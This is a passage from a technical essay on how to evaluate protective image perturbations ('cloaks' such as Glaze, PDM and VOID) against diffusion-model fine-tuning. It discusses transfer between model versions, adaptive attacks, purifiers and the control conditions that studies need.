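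It is also unclear how much of Glaze's loss of protection is due to the script alone. The Glaze paper names Stable Diffusion 2.1 as its base model, but Hönig and colleagues report that the script they received used version 1.5, so the script and the model version changed together. The version is the less likely cause, because Glaze targets the encoder, which is the same in both versions. The training settings are more likely, but Hönig and colleagues did not vary them one at a time.

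They also found that the developers' script produced substantially worse imitations from unprotected art, though they illustrate this with a single artist. Shan and colleagues had reported that over 95% of their respondents considered undefended imitation successful. Both findings can be true if the artists accepted imitations that look poor beside those from a better script. To separate the causes, a tester would train on cloaked and original art with all four combinations of script and version, and show the results to the same raters.

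The defender also cannot control the captions used in fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues computed their cloak, ACE, on 20 photographs of one person with one caption, then fine-tuned with four different captions. They report that the damage weakened slightly as the wording moved further from the original, but that distortion was strong in every case. Their evidence is a set of sample pictures, all based on that one person's photographs.

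### White, grey and black boxes

Researchers often describe such gaps in knowledge with the terms white-box, grey-box and black-box. When the terms refer to the defender's knowledge of the attacker's base model, a white-box test uses a cloak that she computed on that same model. In a black-box test she doesn't know his model, and in a grey-box test she knows something about it, such as its family. Papers also use the terms for what the attacker knows or can access. Hönig and colleagues call an attack black-box if the attacker needs only a fine-tuning service and no access to the model's weights. Shan and colleagues use "white-box access" to describe an imitator who knows how Glaze works and which feature extractor it uses.

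Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) use the terms in yet another way in *PersGuard*, and their table is easy to misread as a test across models. PersGuard is a hidden rule that a model's publisher builds into the weights before release, not a cloak. It makes a model fine-tuned on a protected subject produce, for example, a rabbit instead of a particular dog. For comparison, they tested four cloaks, mostly on pictures of objects and pets. They used DINO, a general-purpose image network, to measure how closely the output resembled real pictures of the subject. Lower similarity means better protection.

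| Cloak | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| PAP | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| SimAC | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| DisDiff | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

In the white-box column, the defender knows the rare string, the class word and the captions that the attacker will use. In the grey-box column, the attacker uses different ones, such as "xyz puppy". The base model is the same in both, so comparing the columns tests whether protection carries over to different captions. It does, with similarity rising by no more than 0.025 from the white-box column to the grey-box column.

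For the black-box column, Liu and colleagues gave two thirds of each subject's pictures to the defender and the remaining third to the attacker, so the attacker trained only on uncloaked pictures. The rise from 0.68 to 0.89 for Anti-DreamBooth therefore measures the harm done by uncloaked pictures and is not evidence that the cloak fails to transfer to another model.

The black-box column is more useful as an undefended control, which the table otherwise lacks. Undefended fine-tuning elsewhere in the paper gives similarities of 0.83 to 0.84, somewhat below the 0.88 to 0.89 here, probably because the sets of pictures differ. The column also roughly indicates the noise, because if all four results come from clean pictures, the spread of about 0.01 between them is chance. The small increases for Anti-DreamBooth and DisDiff in the grey-box column are only slightly larger than that. SimAC's result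 is identical to four decimal places in the white-box and grey-box columns, which is an odd coincidence for models trained on different captions.

### A different fine-tuning method

Changing the training method changes which parts of the model learn from the cloaked images. Liang and Wu gave this as the reason their denoiser cloak protected Van Gogh's paintings less well under DreamBooth than under textual inversion.

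Zheng and colleagues tested the opposite change. Their cloak, ACE, trains its surrogate with LoRA, and they tested it against an attacker who updates the full model with DreamBooth. The paper gives sample pictures but no scores for this test. In the pictures, ACE still covered the output with texture, while Anti-DreamBooth mainly reduced its variety. A tester who looked only at picture quality might conclude that Anti-DreamBooth had failed, even though a model that keeps producing the same few pictures is less useful to an imitator.

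It is uncertain how often artists will face each fine-tuning method. Zheng and colleagues say LoRA accounts for more than 90% of open-source customization, but they found that it accounted for 78% of the 50 highest-rated models on the model-sharing site CivitAI.

The undefended control also varies with the method. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, undefended similarity was 0.83 with DreamBooth, 0.82 with LoRA and 0.79 with textual inversion. A cloak with no effect would seem to lower similarity by 0.04 if a tester compared its textual inversion result with the DreamBooth control.

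### Other versions of Stable Diffusion

Zheng and colleagues ran the most complete test of whether protection transfers between model versions. They took 20 photographs of each of five people and computed ACE cloaks at a strength of 4/255 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1. They then fine-tuned each version with LoRA on each set of cloaked photographs. Their score, a variant of CLIP-IQA, measures how well a picture matches a caption describing a bad photograph, so higher values mean more damage, the reverse of the usual scale.

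| Surrogate | Attacker uses 1.4 | Attacker uses 1.5 | Attacker uses 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cloak | 20.3 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| 1.4 | 38.1 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| 1.5 | 36.7 | 32.1 | 45.1 |
| 2.1 | 46.1 | 39.1 | 43.9 |

On this measure, cloaks work about as well when the attacker uses a different model version from the one for which the defender computed them. The largest value in each column is always one where surrogate and attacker differ, and when the attacker uses version 1.5, the matching cloak does the least damage. Cloaks raise the score above the control by an average of 19.3 points in the three matched cases and 20.9 points in the six mismatched ones. For ACE+, a variant that also attacks the encoder, the averages are 31.3 and 30.0.

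Two features of the test limit that conclusion. Each value comes from photographs of five people, and the paper reports no variation between training runs, so differences of several points within a column may be due to chance. The table also shows transfer only between closely related models, which all encode images in the same way. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 differ only in training length, and version 2.1 has a new text encoder but the same image encoder.

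A quality score also doesn't capture changes in how the imitation fails. When the attacker used version 2.1, the fine-tuned model tended to draw the wrong person instead of covering the right one with the cloak's pattern. That version learned the right person from uncloaked photographs, so the cloak caused the failure. Someone who fears fake pictures of herself may prefer a sharp picture of a stranger, but evaluators would need a measure of likeness to record that result.

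Zheng and colleagues suspect that image size caused this change. Version 2.1 is designed for images 768 pixels wide and versions 1.4 and 1.5 for images 512 pixels wide, but all the cloaked photographs were 512 pixels wide, to avoid resizing that might distort the cloak. Version and resolution therefore changed together. Zheng and colleagues also blame the size mismatch for weaker protection when the surrogate is 2.1 and the attacker uses an older version, but their fine-tuning scores show no such weakness, since the cloak made with 2.1 did the most damage on both older versions.

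### A different autoencoder

Every cloak for a latent diffusion model affects the denoiser through the encoder. Adding the cloak $\delta$ to an image $x$ shifts the latent by $\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{E}(x)$. If the attacker's model uses a different encoder $\mathcal{E}'$, the shift is $\mathcal{E}'(x+\delta) - \mathcal{E}'(x)$, which may be much smaller or point in an unrelated direction. A new autoencoder can therefore weaken cloaks that target the denoiser as well as those that target the encoder.

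In 2023, Shan and colleagues tested whether Glaze still protects art when the artist and the attacker use different feature extractors. The attacker used Stable Diffusion with its own extractor, while the artist computed the cloak on one of two others. Both differed from the attacker's in architecture, and one was trained only on photographs of celebrities' faces. Artists rated the protection successful in more than 90.2% of cases, compared with about 93% when the extractors matched. Because only the artist's extractor changed and the attacker's model stayed the same, one control without cloaking served for all the results.

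Surprisingly, an extractor trained on faces is almost as good a surrogate for protecting paintings. Autoencoders may learn similar features whatever pictures they are trained on, or artists may simply have rated any imitation made from visibly disturbed images as a failure. The low rating for Fawkes, the cloak adapted from face recognition, is evidence against the second explanation, but a control with random noise would settle the question more directly. The result also comes from the evaluation whose script later proved so important.

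A second test used a commercial service, scenario.gg, which trains an imitating model from uploaded pictures without disclosing its base model or method. Artists rated Glaze successful in 92.5% of cases for current artists and 92.1% for historical ones. The same ratings for uncloaked art were 6.2% and 7.2%, so the cloak added about 85 to 86 percentage points, compared with 89 to 90 in the main experiment. This was a realistic black-box test for 2023, but nobody outside the company could tell how far its model differed from the surrogate. If the service fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, as Shan and colleagues thought most imitators did, its autoencoder may have been the same as the surrogate's.

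### Diffusion transformers

The larger change comes with newer generators such as Flux (Black Forest Labs, 2024) and Qwen-Image (Alibaba, 2025). Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 denoise with a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the latent and then enlarges it. The newer models use a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into patches and processes them as a sequence.

A hypothesis by Zheng and colleagues helps explain why this could matter. They propose that a cloaked image causes a particular error in the base model's predictions. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to compensate for that error, and the compensation appears as a pattern in the new pictures it generates. For ACE, the error before fine-tuning and the fine-tuned model's error on clean images had a cosine similarity of −0.30, so they pointed in partly opposite directions, as the hypothesis predicts. If the hypothesis is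 right, a cloak transfers only if the attacker's base model also makes a substantial error on the cloaked image. Fine-tuning would not teach this compensation to a transformer that predicts the cloaked gouache about as well as the original.

Three technical differences could prevent the error from carrying over. The first is joint attention. A U-Net connects the picture with the words of the prompt through separate cross-attention layers, which cloaks such as DisDiff, CAAT and StyleProtect exploit. Flux and Qwen-Image process words and image patches together in the same attention layers, so they have no direct counterpart to the layers these cloaks target. A defender could still compute a new cloak against the joint layers.

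The models also have a different training objective, flow matching. The training mixes a latent $z$ with noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line, and the network predicts the direction of that line:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z + t\,\epsilon, \qquad L_{\mathrm{FM}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|v_\theta(z_t,t,c) - (\epsilon - z)\big\|_2^2$$

This looks like a new target, and a cloak designed to raise the old denoising loss might seem to have lost its purpose. But the two predictions are convertible. Rearranging the first equation gives $\epsilon = z_t + (1-t)(\epsilon - z)$, so every prediction of the direction implies a prediction of the noise, and

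$$\big\|\hat\epsilon - \epsilon\big\|_2^2 = (1-t)^2\,\big\|v_\theta - (\epsilon - z)\big\|_2^2$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the implied noise prediction. At a given noise level, a cloak that raises one error raises the other. Flow matching mainly changes how much each noise level counts, so on its own it should be the smallest of the three obstacles.

The autoencoder probably matters more. Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 compress a 512 × 512 pixel picture into a latent of 64 × 64 × 4 numbers. The autoencoders of Flux and Qwen-Image keep 16 numbers at each position instead of four. They preserve more fine detail, possibly including the cloak, but that does not necessarily help the defender. An encoder can record a faint texture accurately without encoding it as a change in style, and the fine-tuned model might then reproduce only the texture.

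These are reasons to expect poor transfer, but there is little direct evidence. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two diffusion transformers, Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, only to test their own hidden rule, and did not test any of the four cloaks on them. Shan and colleagues, Hönig and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues did not fine-tune a diffusion transformer on cloaked images.

Zhao and colleagues (2026) study mismatched models more closely, but mainly for editing. Their tests cover 2,100 edits of portraits, objects and animals under six cloaks. The editor is either the same model that the defender used as a surrogate or a different one, for example Stable Diffusion 2.0 when the surrogate was 1.5. They also test both matched and mismatched editors on images that were processed before the edit, to separate the effect of processing from that of the mismatch. They conclude that cloaks transfer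 poorly between dissimilar models.

That conclusion does not carry over directly to fine-tuning. An editing model processes a single picture without changing its weights, whereas fine-tuning trains the model on the same cloaked pictures repeatedly, so a small error could build up. The step from version 1.5 to 2.0 is also small, since the two share an encoder. Zhao and colleagues offer indirect evidence about transformers, because one of their purifiers uses a diffusion transformer to redraw cloaked pictures and restores much of their usefulness for editing. A cloak that badly disturbed the transformer should have spoiled the redrawn picture. But the purifier adds noise first, and its makers trained it for this kind of reconstruction, so its success is not due to the architecture alone.

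Zhao and colleagues also point out that failed transfer has a worse consequence for generators than for classifiers. If a perturbation doesn't fool a second classifier, the failure is limited to that classifier. But a generator unaffected by the cloak can redraw the picture without it, and the clean copy then works in every other model, including the one the defender computed the cloak for.

Much of the testing nevertheless uses old models. Kang and colleagues' benchmark and most of Liu and colleagues' experiments use Stable Diffusion 2.1, which dates from 2022. Zheng and colleagues justified their choice of versions by arguing that the Stable Diffusion family accounted for most unauthorised customization and that its rivals were either closed or lacked good tools for fine-tuning. That argument no longer holds, because Flux and Qwen-Image have open weights and anyone can fine-tune them with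 LoRA. Old models remain useful for comparing cloaks with earlier results, but Oldfield can't learn from them what a present-day imitator will get from her gouaches.

### What a transfer table must hold fixed

Transfer tests should change one thing at a time, using the same cloaked files, artworks, captions, test prompts and scoring method throughout. If a new model needs larger pictures, the tester should enlarge the control's originals in the same way as the cloaked files. Recomputing the cloak for each new model tests whether the method can be adapted, which doesn't help an artist whose files are already online.

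A learning rate that suits Stable Diffusion 2.1 may be far too high or too low for Flux, and a badly trained imitator makes any cloak look effective. It is therefore better to tune the training settings for each model on uncloaked art until the imitation is convincing, and then use the same settings for the cloaked files.

Each model also needs its own undefended control. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the similarity of undefended imitations to the subject varied considerably with the base model:

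| Base model | Undefended similarity (DINO) |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.83 |
| SDXL | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.72 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.74 |

If a tester measured the control on SDXL and a cloak that does nothing on Stable Diffusion 3, the cloak would appear to lower the similarity by 0.13. For comparison, Anti-DreamBooth actually lowered it by about 0.16 in the white-box test, from 0.84 without a defense.

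The error can also make protection seem to carry over less well than it does. In Zheng and colleagues' table, the cloak computed on version 1.4 added 17.8 points over the model's own control when the attacker used 1.4, and 18.7 when he used 2.1. The raw score was lower on 2.1 (35.5, against 38.1 on 1.4) because undefended pictures from 2.1 also scored lower.

For a style score that runs between the base model and the undefended imitation, a tester has to measure both ends again on every model. Suppose Oldfield's cloak, computed on Stable Diffusion 2.1, produces these invented results:

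| Attacker's model | Base model | Undefended imitation | Cloaked imitation | Protection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A diffusion transformer | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The cloak removed half of what Stable Diffusion 2.1 had learned from her work and about an eighth of what the transformer had learned. The cloaked imitations are equally similar to her gouaches on both models, so a table with only that column would wrongly suggest perfect transfer. The transformer's undefended imitation is also weak, at 0.52, so the tester should first find out whether better training settings would raise it.

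## What makes an attack adaptive

The attacker in a transfer test ignores Marta Oldfield's cloak. An attack is adaptive if the attacker chose or designed it based on the particular defence he faces. If he would have done exactly the same thing had Oldfield used a different tool, his attack is not adaptive, however badly it damages the cloak.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of an adaptive attack comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. In that research, the attacker alters the image and the defender builds the model, the reverse of cloaking. Many defences passed their authors' tests but failed soon afterwards.

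Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting altered images. An attack designed only to fool the classifier is an easy test for such a detector. Carlini and Wagner included the detector in the attack's objective, so they could search for images that fooled both the classifier and the detector, and they evaded all ten methods. They also distinguished between attackers who are unaware of the detector, those who know its design but not its trained weights, and those who know everything about it.

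In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found a common reason for such failures. Standard attacks follow the gradient, which shows how each pixel should change to increase the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences they studied made that gradient useless, for instance by adding a step without a derivative or by randomising the input. The standard attacks failed even though images that fooled the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, using attacks that approximated the step without a derivative or averaged over the randomness.

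By 2020, papers proposing defences routinely included adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented all thirteen defences it examined, although each had been published with an attempt at an adaptive evaluation. Each defence needed its own tailored attack, so a tester cannot meet the requirement by running a standard method that is called "adaptive".

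Carlini and Tramèr later worked on cloaks with Hönig and colleagues. Testing a cloak is slower than testing a classifier's defence, because each attempt requires fine-tuning a model and judging the resulting pictures. That may be one reason many cloak papers use a short, fixed list of attacks.

### What counts and what doesn't

Ordinary fine-tuning is not adaptive, even if it happens to defeat the cloak. So when Glaze did poorly against the off-the-shelf script of Hönig and colleagues, its protection had failed to transfer. If an attacker tries five scripts on Oldfield's cloaked files and keeps the one that best imitates her style, his choice of script is adaptive.

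An evaluation that uses a fixed list of transformations, such as JPEG compression, blur and resizing, tests every cloak the same way. Park and colleagues' formal description of the attacker allows purification only with "a transform that does not depend on the protection method", which excludes adaptive attacks by definition. A fixed list is still useful for comparing cloaks and for checking whether protection survives the processing that websites routinely apply to uploaded pictures.

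General purifiers are harder to classify. DiffPure, for example, adds noise to a picture and has a diffusion model redraw it. Its developers did not design it to defeat Oldfield's tool, but an attacker can run her tool on his own pictures, try several purifiers on the results and use the best one. That makes his choice of purifier adaptive, even if the purifier itself is not. IMPRESS is somewhere in between, because its developers built it to defeat style cloaks in general.

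An attack is adaptive if the attacker uses what he knows about the cloak to defeat it, so white-box knowledge alone doesn't make an attack adaptive. Someone who has read a cloak's source code but compresses the files as he would any others is making a non-adaptive attack. Knowing the internals isn't always an advantage. Hönig and colleagues included one white-box method, but their most successful methods needed only access to a fine-tuning service.

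The clearest case of an adaptive attack is training a network to remove a particular tool's cloaks. The attacker uses the tool to cloak images whose originals he has, then trains the network to recover the originals from the cloaked copies. The network learns the traces of that tool and may be useless against another. The attacker needs a working copy of the tool, but not its code. Glaze's code was not public, but Hönig and colleagues cloaked their test images with the released Windows application.

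### One changed step

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze against a two-stage purifier that compresses the cloaked picture as a JPEG to weaken the perturbation, then repairs the lost quality with an upscaler, a diffusion model that enlarges pictures and fills in detail. They reported that Glaze withstood it. Hönig and colleagues later kept the upscaler but replaced the compression with random noise, and this version removed much of the protection.

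The difference arises because the upscaler was trained on images containing Gaussian noise, so it had learned to remove noise but not JPEG compression artefacts. Hönig and colleagues found that it magnified those artefacts.

It is debatable whether so small a change makes the attack adaptive. Hönig and colleagues started from Glaze's published test and replaced the step that didn't work, so knowledge of Glaze guided their search. But their observation was about the upscaler, and they used the same purifier against Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. An attacker facing a different tool would have done the same thing, so by the check above the purifier is general, and only the search for it was adaptive. That makes the result worse for Glaze, because its cloaks fail even against an attack that isn't adaptive.

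The fixed list missed this weakness because an entry such as "upscaling" covers many procedures, and the tester had run only one. When a purifier is badly assembled, the test result mostly reflects the tester's skill as an attacker. The same thing happened with Mist, whose developers had tested it against DiffPure with an outdated, low-resolution model. Hönig and colleagues report significantly better purification with a more recent model.

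### Purifiers the defender has already seen

After Hönig and colleagues disclosed their results, Glaze's developers released version 2.1, which protects against the specific attacks in the study. Those attacks can still test whether the fix works, but they don't measure how well version 2.1 resists an attacker who adapts to it.

The reason is the same as for testing a student on questions she has already practised. Let $s(\delta,\phi)$ be the protection score that a cloak $\delta$ retains after purifier $\phi$. A defender who designs the cloak against a list $P$ makes the average score over that list as high as possible. The attacker sees the finished cloak and chooses from a larger set $\Phi$, which includes the list:

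$$\min_{\phi \in \Phi} s(\delta,\phi) \;\le\; \min_{\phi \in P} s(\delta,\phi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{\phi \in P} s(\delta,\phi)$$

Optimising a cloak against a list of attacks raises its average protection over that list, but does not guarantee any level of protection against an adaptive attacker.

Park and colleagues trained one version of their cloak, PDM, against JPEG compression, resizing and added noise, and another without any purifiers. Comparing the two shows how far such training carries over. The table shows how much each version lowered the likeness score FSS, compared with uncloaked photographs that went through the same purifier.

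| Purifier | Used in training | Reduction, PDM trained without purifiers | Reduction, PDM trained with purifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75% | 83% |
| JPEG | Yes | 50% | 71% |
| Resizing (bilinear) | Yes | 30% | 58% |
| Resizing (Lanczos) | No | 49% | 65% |
| Blur | No | 40% | 59% |
| WebP | No | 17% | 49% |
| Noisy upscaling | No | −1% | −1% |
| Redrawing with FLUX | No | −4% | 4% |

The training generalised to light purifiers it had not included, but only to similar ones, since Lanczos is another way of resizing and WebP another way of compressing. It did not help against noisy upscaling, and the 4% against FLUX is too small to mean much with ten people and no measure of spread. An attacker who can choose will use a purifier from the last two rows. Both are general purifiers, so even these results don't show what an attack designed specifically against PDM could achieve.

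### Five recent defences

The table summarises how the developers of five recent defences tested them against purification. The last column shows whether the main results include uncloaked images that went through the same purifiers.

| Defence | Purifiers used in its design | Purifiers and other countermeasures tested | Attacker who knew the defence | Purified originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGuard | Cropping, resizing, diffusion purifiers, an upscaler | Noise, cropping with resizing, DiffPure, noisy upscaling, an online enhancer | No | Yes |
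| Anti-Tamper Perturbation | None | JPEG, resizing, GridPure | Yes, at three levels | No |
| h-space attack | None | Noise, blur, JPEG, resizing, super-resolution | No | No |
| VOID | None | Noise, smoothing, JPEG, IMPRESS, IMPRESS++, upscaling, two changes to the imitation method | Yes | No |
| PDM | JPEG, resizing, noise | JPEG, WebP, blur, resizing, noisy upscaling, redrawing with FLUX | No | Yes |

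StyleGuard comes closest to the mistake of testing a cloak on models the defender has already seen, but Li and colleagues avoided the plainest form of it. Their cloak raises the denoising error of several purifiers and one upscaler, and they tested it against a different purification model and an upscaler with a different architecture. After noisy upscaling, precision was 0.00 for StyleGuard and 0.60 for uncloaked art, where a low value means a failed imitation.

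The part of StyleGuard that targets purifiers may contribute little to its resistance to purification. Without that part, precision after noisy upscaling had already fallen to 0.10. Adding it raised FID by 26 points after noisy upscaling but by 39 points without purification, so it seems to strengthen the cloak generally. Li and colleagues assume an attacker with some awareness of the protection, but they don't test an attack designed against StyleGuard. An online image enhancer, which they could use but not inspect, brought the imitations visibly closer to Van Gogh's style, although they remained worse than imitations from clean art. The paper lists commercial upscalers as a limitation.

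Li, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation*, add a fragile hidden message to a cloaked photograph, and a fine-tuning service refuses any photograph whose message has changed. A random mask assigns some of the image's frequency components to the message and the rest to the cloak. JPEG compression, resizing and GridPure (a purifier developed against cloaks) all damaged the message, so the service refused every request. Li and colleagues count each refusal as successful protection and report a protection rate of 100%.

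That figure measures the gatekeeper rather than the cloak. An attacker who trains on his own computer avoids the gatekeeper, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method then works like an ordinary cloak. The missing control also matters here, because an uncloaked photograph carries no hidden message. By the stated rule, the service should presumably refuse it too and score 100% without any cloak.

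Li and colleagues tested attackers with different degrees of knowledge, which few papers on cloaks do. The attackers tried to weaken the cloak by rounding frequency components without disturbing the message. An attacker who knew the mask but not the size of the image blocks corrupted about 32% of the message, and one who knew the block size but not the mask corrupted about 50%, the same as chance. The service would have caught both, but an attacker who knew both secrets passed the check, and the protection rate fell to 33%.

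They consider this last case extremely unlikely because there are about $2^{786414}$ possible masks. That rules out random guessing, but the mask could still leak, or an attacker could infer something about it from many protected photographs, which they did not test.

The h-space attack is a cloak, despite its name. Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, aim it at the middle block of the denoiser, where the network represents a picture most abstractly. Their purification test follows the one used earlier for ACE. They did not use the test's transformations to compute the cloak, so the test fairly checks whether protection survives ordinary processing. However, the attacker in the test does not know about the middle block or exploit its role.

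*VOID* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the most ambitious tests of the five. The encoder of a latent diffusion model outputs a mean and a measure of uncertainty, then draws the latent at random from the distribution they define. VOID inflates the uncertainty so that the latent becomes mostly noise. It also weakens the signal by which the text prompt steers the denoiser.

Qiu and colleagues describe two of their countermeasures as aware of the defence's mechanism, but neither targets VOID in particular. One concentrates training or editing on high noise levels, where they had found that rival cloaks become less effective. VOID does slightly better there, so an attacker who understood VOID would not choose this countermeasure. Against fine-tuning, it left VOID's FID unchanged at 417. The other countermeasure, DiffShortcut, was published in 2024, before VOID, but was still the most effective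 in the comparison, reducing the FID from 417 to 163.

Qiu and colleagues also built an attack specifically for VOID. It retrains the encoder, decoder and denoiser together so that the model reproduces the protected picture, and one version pushes the encoder's uncertainty back towards its normal range. The attack lowered the FID from 247 to 219 when the attacker's model matched the surrogate, and from 199 to 176 when it didn't. They report that the pictures remained severely blurred and that the attack was resource-intensive, needing about 79 GB of graphics memory and roughly two hours.

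This is a real adaptive attack, but one attempt can't establish whether the defence is robust. It targets image editing rather than style learning, and two hours on one data-centre processor is not much for a commercial forger. The attacker also runs the encoder himself and decides how to use its output, so a tester should look for attacks on the encoder that need less computation before calling the defence robust.

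When Qiu and colleagues compare VOID with the rival cloaks ACE and Smooth under Gaussian noise, all six of the rivals' FID scores are exactly 10.00 lower than the scores reported elsewhere without noise. ACE, for example, goes from 219.69 to 209.69 under fine-tuning and from 84.60 to 74.60 under SVDiff, another training method. Six independent measurements are very unlikely to differ by the same amount to two decimal places, so these scores are weak evidence that VOID resists noise better than its rivals.

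### Damage done by the purifier

A purifier can spoil even an uncloaked picture. If a tester purifies only the cloaked images, a poor imitation may be due to the cloak or the purifier. To separate these effects, testers can also train on originals purified in the same way, which is the control they most easily forget.

Let $S(\cdot)$ be the similarity of the imitation to the artist's work after training on the images in brackets. The total loss of similarity then has two parts:

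$$S(x) - S(\phi(x+\delta)) = \underbrace{S(x) - S(\phi(x))}_{\text{damage by the purifier}} + \underbrace{S(\phi(x)) - S(\phi(x+\delta))}_{\text{remaining effect of the cloak}}$$

Park and colleagues report the values needed to separate the purifier's effect from the cloak's. On paintings, the undefended imitation had a CSD of 0.414. Redrawing the uncloaked paintings with FLUX lowered the CSD to 0.362, so the purifier alone accounts for a loss of 0.052. When the attacker redrew PDM-cloaked paintings, the CSD was 0.368. The cloak's remaining effect is therefore −0.006, which is no protection. The cloak appears to have kept some effect only if 0.368 is compared with the undefended 0.414.

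The effect can be much larger with FID. In the StyleGuard tests by Li and colleagues, cropping and resizing raised the FID of imitations made from uncloaked art from 234 to 275. The same treatment gave an FID of 295 for Mist-cloaked art. Cropping and resizing therefore account for two thirds of the 62 points of protection that Mist seems to retain when measured against the unpurified control.

Xu and colleagues report results that are hard to interpret without this control. They use a version of CLIP-IQA in which a higher score means a worse picture. After purification by super-resolution, the score rose from 24.0 to 33.2 for AdvDM and from 31.8 to 36.8 for the stronger of their own two cloaks. If both tests used the same faces and training method, it is more likely that super-resolution changed the photographs in a way that made all the imitations worse than that it strengthened every cloak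 in the comparison. The gap between AdvDM and the stronger cloak also shrank from 7.8 points to 3.6, as one would expect if the purifier caused most of the damage.

An evaluation should report the purifier's damage separately from the rest of the loss. The cloak causes this damage indirectly, because the attacker would have had no reason to purify Oldfield's gouaches if she had not cloaked them. The damage can therefore count as protection against an attacker who has no better purifier, and the total loss shows what he ends up with. But another attacker may find a gentler purifier that avoids the damage.

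Purifying the uncloaked originals as a control matters less for a claim that an attack works. In the pairwise comparisons by Hönig and colleagues, the control came from untouched originals, so any damage by the purifier counted against the attack. An attack that does well in that comparison has overcome both the cloak and its own side effects. A claim that a cloak survived purification needs the purified originals, because without them a purifier that damages images makes the cloak look effective.

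Here is how the control could change the verdict on Oldfield's gouaches, with invented similarity scores and a base model that scores 0.30:

| Training images | As downloaded | Purifier A | Purifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Cloaked copies | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Protection score with the unpurified control | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Protection score with the purified control | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

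Both purifiers remove most of the cloak's effect, but purifier B also ruins the pictures, so a sensible attacker would use purifier A. With the wrong control, B seems to improve the cloak.

### A sound protocol

The tester should fix the version of the tool, its strength and the cloaked files before anyone chooses an attack. Ideally, the attackers are not the people who designed the cloak. They should have the tool and its published description, and the report should state what else they knew and how much computing time they had.

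The tests can then start with the attacks that take the least effort. The first uses a good ordinary training script, and the next ones add light transformations and then the strongest general purifiers available at the time. The attackers should tune each purifier on images cloaked with the tool and check that its steps work together. Results for any purifier that the defender used to design the cloak, and for its close variants, belong in a separate section.

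If the cloak survives, the attackers should target whatever it relies on. That would be the encoder's uncertainty for VOID and the secrecy of the mask for Anti-Tamper Perturbation. They should also train a remover on the tool's output, because anyone with a copy of the tool can do the same. An attack may fail because it contains a mistake, so it is worth trying on a much weaker version of the cloak. If it fails there too, the attack probably needs repair, and its failure is weak evidence that the defence works.

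Evaluators should compare each attack's results with those from the base model, a model fine-tuned on the untouched originals and a model fine-tuned on the purified originals. When a cloak is meant to protect style or likeness, people should judge at least the most successful attacks, because purification can shift automated scores for reasons unrelated to the cloak.

The headline result should be the protection that remains under the most successful attack, not the average over all attacks. But picking the lowest of several noisy scores makes the cloak look worse than it is. Suppose five attacks are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of 0.12 across training seeds, about what Kang and colleagues measured for CSD. The lowest of the five scores will be about 0.14 below the true value on average. To avoid this, the tester can select the most successful attack in one set of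 training runs and measure the protection under it in another.

If no attack succeeds, the tester has shown only that these attackers failed with the knowledge, time and computing power they had. Testers should describe failed attempts as fully as successful ones, and publish the cloaked test files wherever the artists agree, so that others can try attacks the testers didn't think of.

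## What attack studies have found

### IMPRESS and the reply from Glaze's developers

The first purifier designed specifically against style cloaks appeared in 2023, the same year as Glaze. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *IMPRESS*, noticed that a clean painting comes out of a latent diffusion model almost unchanged if the model redraws it without a prompt, whereas a cloaked one comes out different. In their example, a cloaked Monet drifted towards Cubism, the decoy style. They measure this inconsistency with the autoencoder alone:

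$$r(x) = \|x - \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x))\|_2^2$$

IMPRESS searches for an image that looks like the cloaked image but has a small $r$, on the assumption that such an image has also lost the cloak's effect.

For each of several WikiArt artists, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 24 works and generated new pictures. They then used two classifiers, one based on CLIP and the other on a diffusion model, to check whether the artist's genre was among the three best-fitting of 39 labels.

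| Training images | Right genre, CLIP | Right genre, diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 90.8% | 95.4% |
| Cloaked | 42.5% | 42.9% |
| Cloaked, then purified with IMPRESS | 87.0% | 82.3% |

IMPRESS recovered 92% of the lost accuracy on the first classifier and 75% on the second. JPEG compression and resizing each recovered a little under half on the second.

However, Cao and colleagues tested their own version of Glaze, rebuilt from its paper, rather than the released tool. Their version protected much less on nearly the same measure: 42.5% of cloaked imitations of historical painters stayed in the right genre, compared with only 4% in the Glaze paper. Differences in fine-tuning may explain part of the gap, but IMPRESS had less protection to remove than Glaze's developers had reported.

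The prompts also named the artist, and a base model can imitate a painter as famous as Monet from the name alone. Without a score for the base model, the 87.0% doesn't show how much the fine-tuned model learned from the purified files.

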